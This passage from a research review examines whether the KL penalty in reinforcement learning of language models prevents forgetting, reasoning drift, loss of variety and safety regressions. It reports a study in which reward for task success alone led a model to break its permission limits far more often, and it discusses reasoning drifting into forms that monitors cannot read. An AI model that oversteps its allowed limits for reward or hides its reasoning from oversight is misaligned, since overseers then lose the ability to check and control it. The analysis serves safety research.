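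These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05 and made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Without the penalty, the balance of gains and drops was similar in every setting except Llama models trained on instruction following. Instruction following was also the only task on which the 8-billion-parameter Llama model forgot noticeably with the penalty on. Most of these models therefore kept their abilities without either the penalty or clipping.

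The study also weakens the idea that how far a model moves from its starting point determines how much it forgets. Across all models and methods, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on correct answers it had written before training, its divergence on MMLU was 3.0 and it lost 14 points on other tasks. With GRPO on Countdown, its divergence was 34.9 and it lost less than one point. Divergences measured on different tasks' prompts are hard to compare, because a model can completely change how it solves number puzzles without changing how it answers anything else.

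Experiments with models that read images give similar results. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven tasks in turn. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end, and the score on a broad university-level test fell from 52.1% to 40.1%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty (β = 0.01) raised the university-level score to 54.2%. Removing the penalty left retention about the same but made training unstable later on.

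*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports four comparisons of training with and without the penalty, using GRPO and a modified version of it. Forgetting was 1.3 to 2.9 points lower with the penalty in all four, so the penalty may help a little, although each difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

### The penalty applies only to the new task's prompts

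In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that reinforcement learning resists forgetting. They argue that earlier studies used old datasets that the models had probably seen in pretraining, so the skills were easy to keep. They built a sequence of five recent tasks, ranging from medical images to financial charts, and found that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning forgot badly. GRPO's KL penalty didn't reduce the forgetting, and it slowed learning on the new tasks.

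Their explanation is convincing. Training code calculates the penalty on prompts from the current task. A model learning to read financial charts pays for answering chart questions differently, but pays nothing if its answers about medical images change. Luo and colleagues prove that what limits the loss is the divergence on the old task's prompts:

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}| \;\le\; B \sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\, \bar D}$$

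Here $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum response length and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on the old task, with the old model as its first argument. For rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, a $\bar D$ of 0.0001 allows a loss of up to 22 percentage points, and 0.002 allows a total loss. The bound is therefore useful mainly for showing which prompts matter.

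Luo and colleagues propose a method that records which weights moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further movement in those weights. It doesn't need the old prompts, and it consistently reduced forgetting in their tests.

A supervised experiment supports the same explanation. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) penalized divergence from the base model while training Qwen3-8B on financial or science questions. A weak penalty left forgetting essentially unchanged, and a stronger one could slow learning without restoring the lost abilities.

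The usual KL penalty does little to prevent forgetting, so dropping it often causes little harm. The clearest harm was to a model trained with a learned reward and ordinary clipping, which scored 13 points lower on GSM8K without the penalty in Çağatan and colleagues' comparison of step limits.

Learning from the model's own responses should also protect less against forgetting when those responses rarely contain a solution. In a simulation that used simple bell curves in place of language models, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as the new task moved farther from what the starting model already did.

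### Theorems on unreadable reasoning

A reward for correct answers doesn't require the reasoning before them to be readable. This matters because people and monitoring systems read a model's reasoning to check what it is trying to do. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the divergence between how people would respond to a prompt and how the model does:

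$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each response here consists of the reasoning and the final answer. They prove three results:

- Training on answers alone permits unlimited drift. A policy can move towards always writing the least human-like reasoning, followed by the correct answer, and its reward never falls.
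- Supervised training permits only a finite amount, because it holds the model to a fixed set of example texts.
- Any limit on drift lowers the highest reward that a policy can reach.

The third result doesn't fully support Sullivan and Koller's conclusion that developers must accept more drift to keep advancing with this kind of training. To get the highest possible reward, the model must give the best answer every time, so every other answer has a probability of zero. People sometimes give those other answers, which makes the drift infinite even if the model's reasoning is perfectly clear.

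In practice, a model can stay readable while giving up very little accuracy. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but gives correct answers more often. At 99% accuracy its drift is 0.14, and at 99.9999% it is only 1.06. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how steep the trade-off is, and that allowing drift doesn't necessarily cause it. Harder problems may be different if the best way to solve them has no readable form, but the theorem doesn't show that any such problems exist.

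Their measure also reverses the direction of the usual KL penalty, with people's text on the left and the model on the right. It can therefore stay low even when the model writes mostly gibberish. A model that writes like a person 1% of the time and produces gibberish otherwise has a drift of at most log 100, or about 4.6. The divergence used in the usual KL penalty can be much larger. If the gibberish is always the same 100 tokens, and the reference model gives each of them a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is about 680, which reduces the reward by 0.68 even at β = 0.001.

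With a penalty, the best policy can't drift without limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, the exact solution changes any response's log-probability by at most $1/\beta$, so

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi^*) \;\le\; \mathrm{LD}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The extra drift is at most 25 at β = 0.04 and at most 1,000 at β = 0.001. The second limit is very loose. Over a 1,000-token response, it would allow every token of human text to become 2.7 times less likely. The exact solution offers better protection than the bound because it keeps the reference model's relative probabilities of correct responses, so unreadable reasoning becomes more common only if it tends to accompany correct answers. However, a small β does little to keep training near that solution.

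### What the drift experiments compared

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K using two methods, supervised training on the dataset's written solutions and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, with five random seeds for each method. They then cut each model's reasoning off at different points and used three other small models to predict the answer it was leading to, without giving them the question. They treated accurate predictions as a sign that the reasoning was easy to follow.

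The last two columns give the area between the two methods' curves. A negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning. In the final column, the readers were models trained by the same method from other seeds.

| Model | Accuracy, RL | Accuracy, supervised | Other models reading | Same method reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
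| Gemma, 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the pattern to how new the task was to each model. The base Qwen model could already solve many of the problems but kept writing after its answer, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve almost none of the problems and had to learn new behaviour. The Llama and Gemma models trained in separate runs also became harder for one another to follow, which suggests that each developed its own habits.

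The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the task was familiar to only one of them. Accuracy doesn't explain the gap, which remained between checkpoints with similar scores. A bigger problem is that the study compared the reinforcement-learning models with supervised models, not with the starting models. The supervised models were trained on tidy human solutions, so some of the gap may come from supervised training making reasoning clearer rather than reinforcement learning making it worse.

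The experiments also can't show what the KL penalty would have done, because no run included one. The reinforcement-learning runs used DAPO, whose standard recipe has no penalty, and made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect either.

Evidence from larger models suggests a weak penalty isn't enough to keep reasoning readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without supervised examples, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning even though its training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. A reward for keeping to one language made the text more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller take this trade-off as support for their third theorem, but it was seen in one model and could equally reflect the particular reward DeepSeek used.

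### Two findings on variety

The ProRL team found that a small KL penalty helps keep entropy from collapsing, and Yue and colleagues found that a KL penalty greatly lowered pass@128. These findings need not conflict, because entropy and pass@k measure different things.

A model can keep varying its wording while it loses rare methods that it needs to solve some problems. Suppose it can solve a problem only by a method that it tries 1% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) is then 72%. If training cuts the method's frequency to 0.1%, pass@128 drops to 12%, but the entropy of the choice between methods falls by only about 0.05 nats. The entropy of a long response can run to hundreds of nats, so this drop would barely change it.

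The usual KL penalty does little to prevent such a loss. Cutting the method's probability from 1% to 0.1% adds about 0.007 to the divergence, which lowers the reward by seven millionths of a point at β = 0.001. *The Choice of Divergence* found a matching pattern in training, where GRPO lost pass@k with or without the usual penalty, and so did DAPO. Penalties that put more weight on preserving the reference model's behavior, such as the KL divergence with the reference model as the first argument, raised both pass@1 and pass@k.

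This explains why a penalty might fail to help pass@128, but not why the penalty would lower it. In *The Choice of Divergence*, the usual penalty also did worse than no penalty on problems unlike the training set, so Yue and colleagues' result may not be due to chance. Perhaps the penalty slows learning on new problems while doing almost nothing to preserve rare methods.

Whether a penalty helps may also depend on the starting model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses models that learn to find paths through a network. Without a penalty, the variety of their paths keeps declining. A penalty preserves some of it if the base model is already capable, but can hold back learning if the base model is weak. This may explain why some findings disagree, but it fits Yue and colleagues' result poorly, since their base model could already solve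 many of the problems given enough attempts.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* tested the role of the reference model more directly. It trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with six penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.3, and compared the results with replay, which keeps training the model on correct solutions that it found earlier. These are the results at β = 0.3:

| Task | Method | Variety among correct answers | Solved within 8 attempts |
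|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the starting model already scored 0.91 for variety, and the penalty kept it there without reducing success. On MathIR, the penalty gave slightly more variety but left the model unable to solve most problems. A KL penalty can only preserve variety that the reference model has. The penalty of 0.3 is hundreds of times stronger than those in most reasoning recipes, so dropping a penalty of 0.001 probably loses little of this benefit.

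*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@k to continued training on problems the model can already solve. On this account, the model learns to solve new problems but loses variety on earlier ones. If so, removing problems the model always solves, as DAPO does, might protect variety better than a weak penalty. However, this filter still keeps problems the model solves nearly every time.

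Many studies of lost variety don't test the penalty's effect. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, for instance, sets β to zero throughout to isolate the effect of the reward. It shows that variety can collapse without a penalty, but this can also happen with one, as the comparisons above show.

### Refusals and respect for limits

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code seems to affect refusals of harmful requests much less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after training. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

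The harmful share increased for some models, which the average doesn't show. On the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, it rose from 9.9% to 15.7% for the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and from 14.3% to 17.1% for the 7-billion-parameter one. A mathematics model's large improvement, from 62.6% to 38.0%, helped to offset these increases in the average. Developers care most about the instruction-tuned models because those models have learned to refuse. The 32-billion-parameter model's results on the four smaller sets were mixed, so the evidence supports at most a small loss.

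Cho and colleagues trained their own models with β between 0.0001 and 0.001 and report no run without a penalty. Their case for the penalty is theoretical. Starting from the exact KL-penalised solution, they prove that safety doesn't change if a response's safety is statistically independent of its success. Without independence, the change is at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

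When β is small and rewards are 0 or 1, this bound is close to $\sqrt{1/p - 1}$, where $p$ is the reference model's success rate. A safety score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1, so the bound restricts the change only if the reference model already succeeds more than half the time. If it solves a problem 30% of the time, for example, the bound is about 1.5 and has no effect.

The independence result has a different weakness because it treats each prompt separately. A mathematics reward never scores a response to a harmful request, so if prompts were separate, mathematics training would leave those responses unchanged at any β, including zero. Refusals can change because all prompts share the same weights, which the theorem leaves out. The penalty doesn't directly constrain refusals either, since the training code calculates it on mathematics prompts.

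Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct test. They averaged forgetting over several tasks, including two safety sets, and dropping a penalty of 0.05 mostly left that average unchanged. But refusals could have changed without affecting the average much.

Safety can decline sharply when breaking a rule helps the model succeed. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studied tasks that limit what a model may do but can still be completed within those limits. Before training, the model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts when its permissions were restricted. Training on task success alone cut this to 25.0%, while training that also subtracted reward for violations raised it to 91.7%. Only the reward differed between the two trained models, so the KL penalty does not explain the difference in safety.

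A KL penalty of the usual strength would have done little to prevent the violations. A shift from 72.9% to 25.0% on a single decision is a KL divergence of only about 0.5. For that shift, the penalty would subtract 0.02 of reward at β = 0.04 and 0.0005 at β = 0.001, so even a small gain from breaking the rules would outweigh it. Subtracting reward for violations removes that gain.
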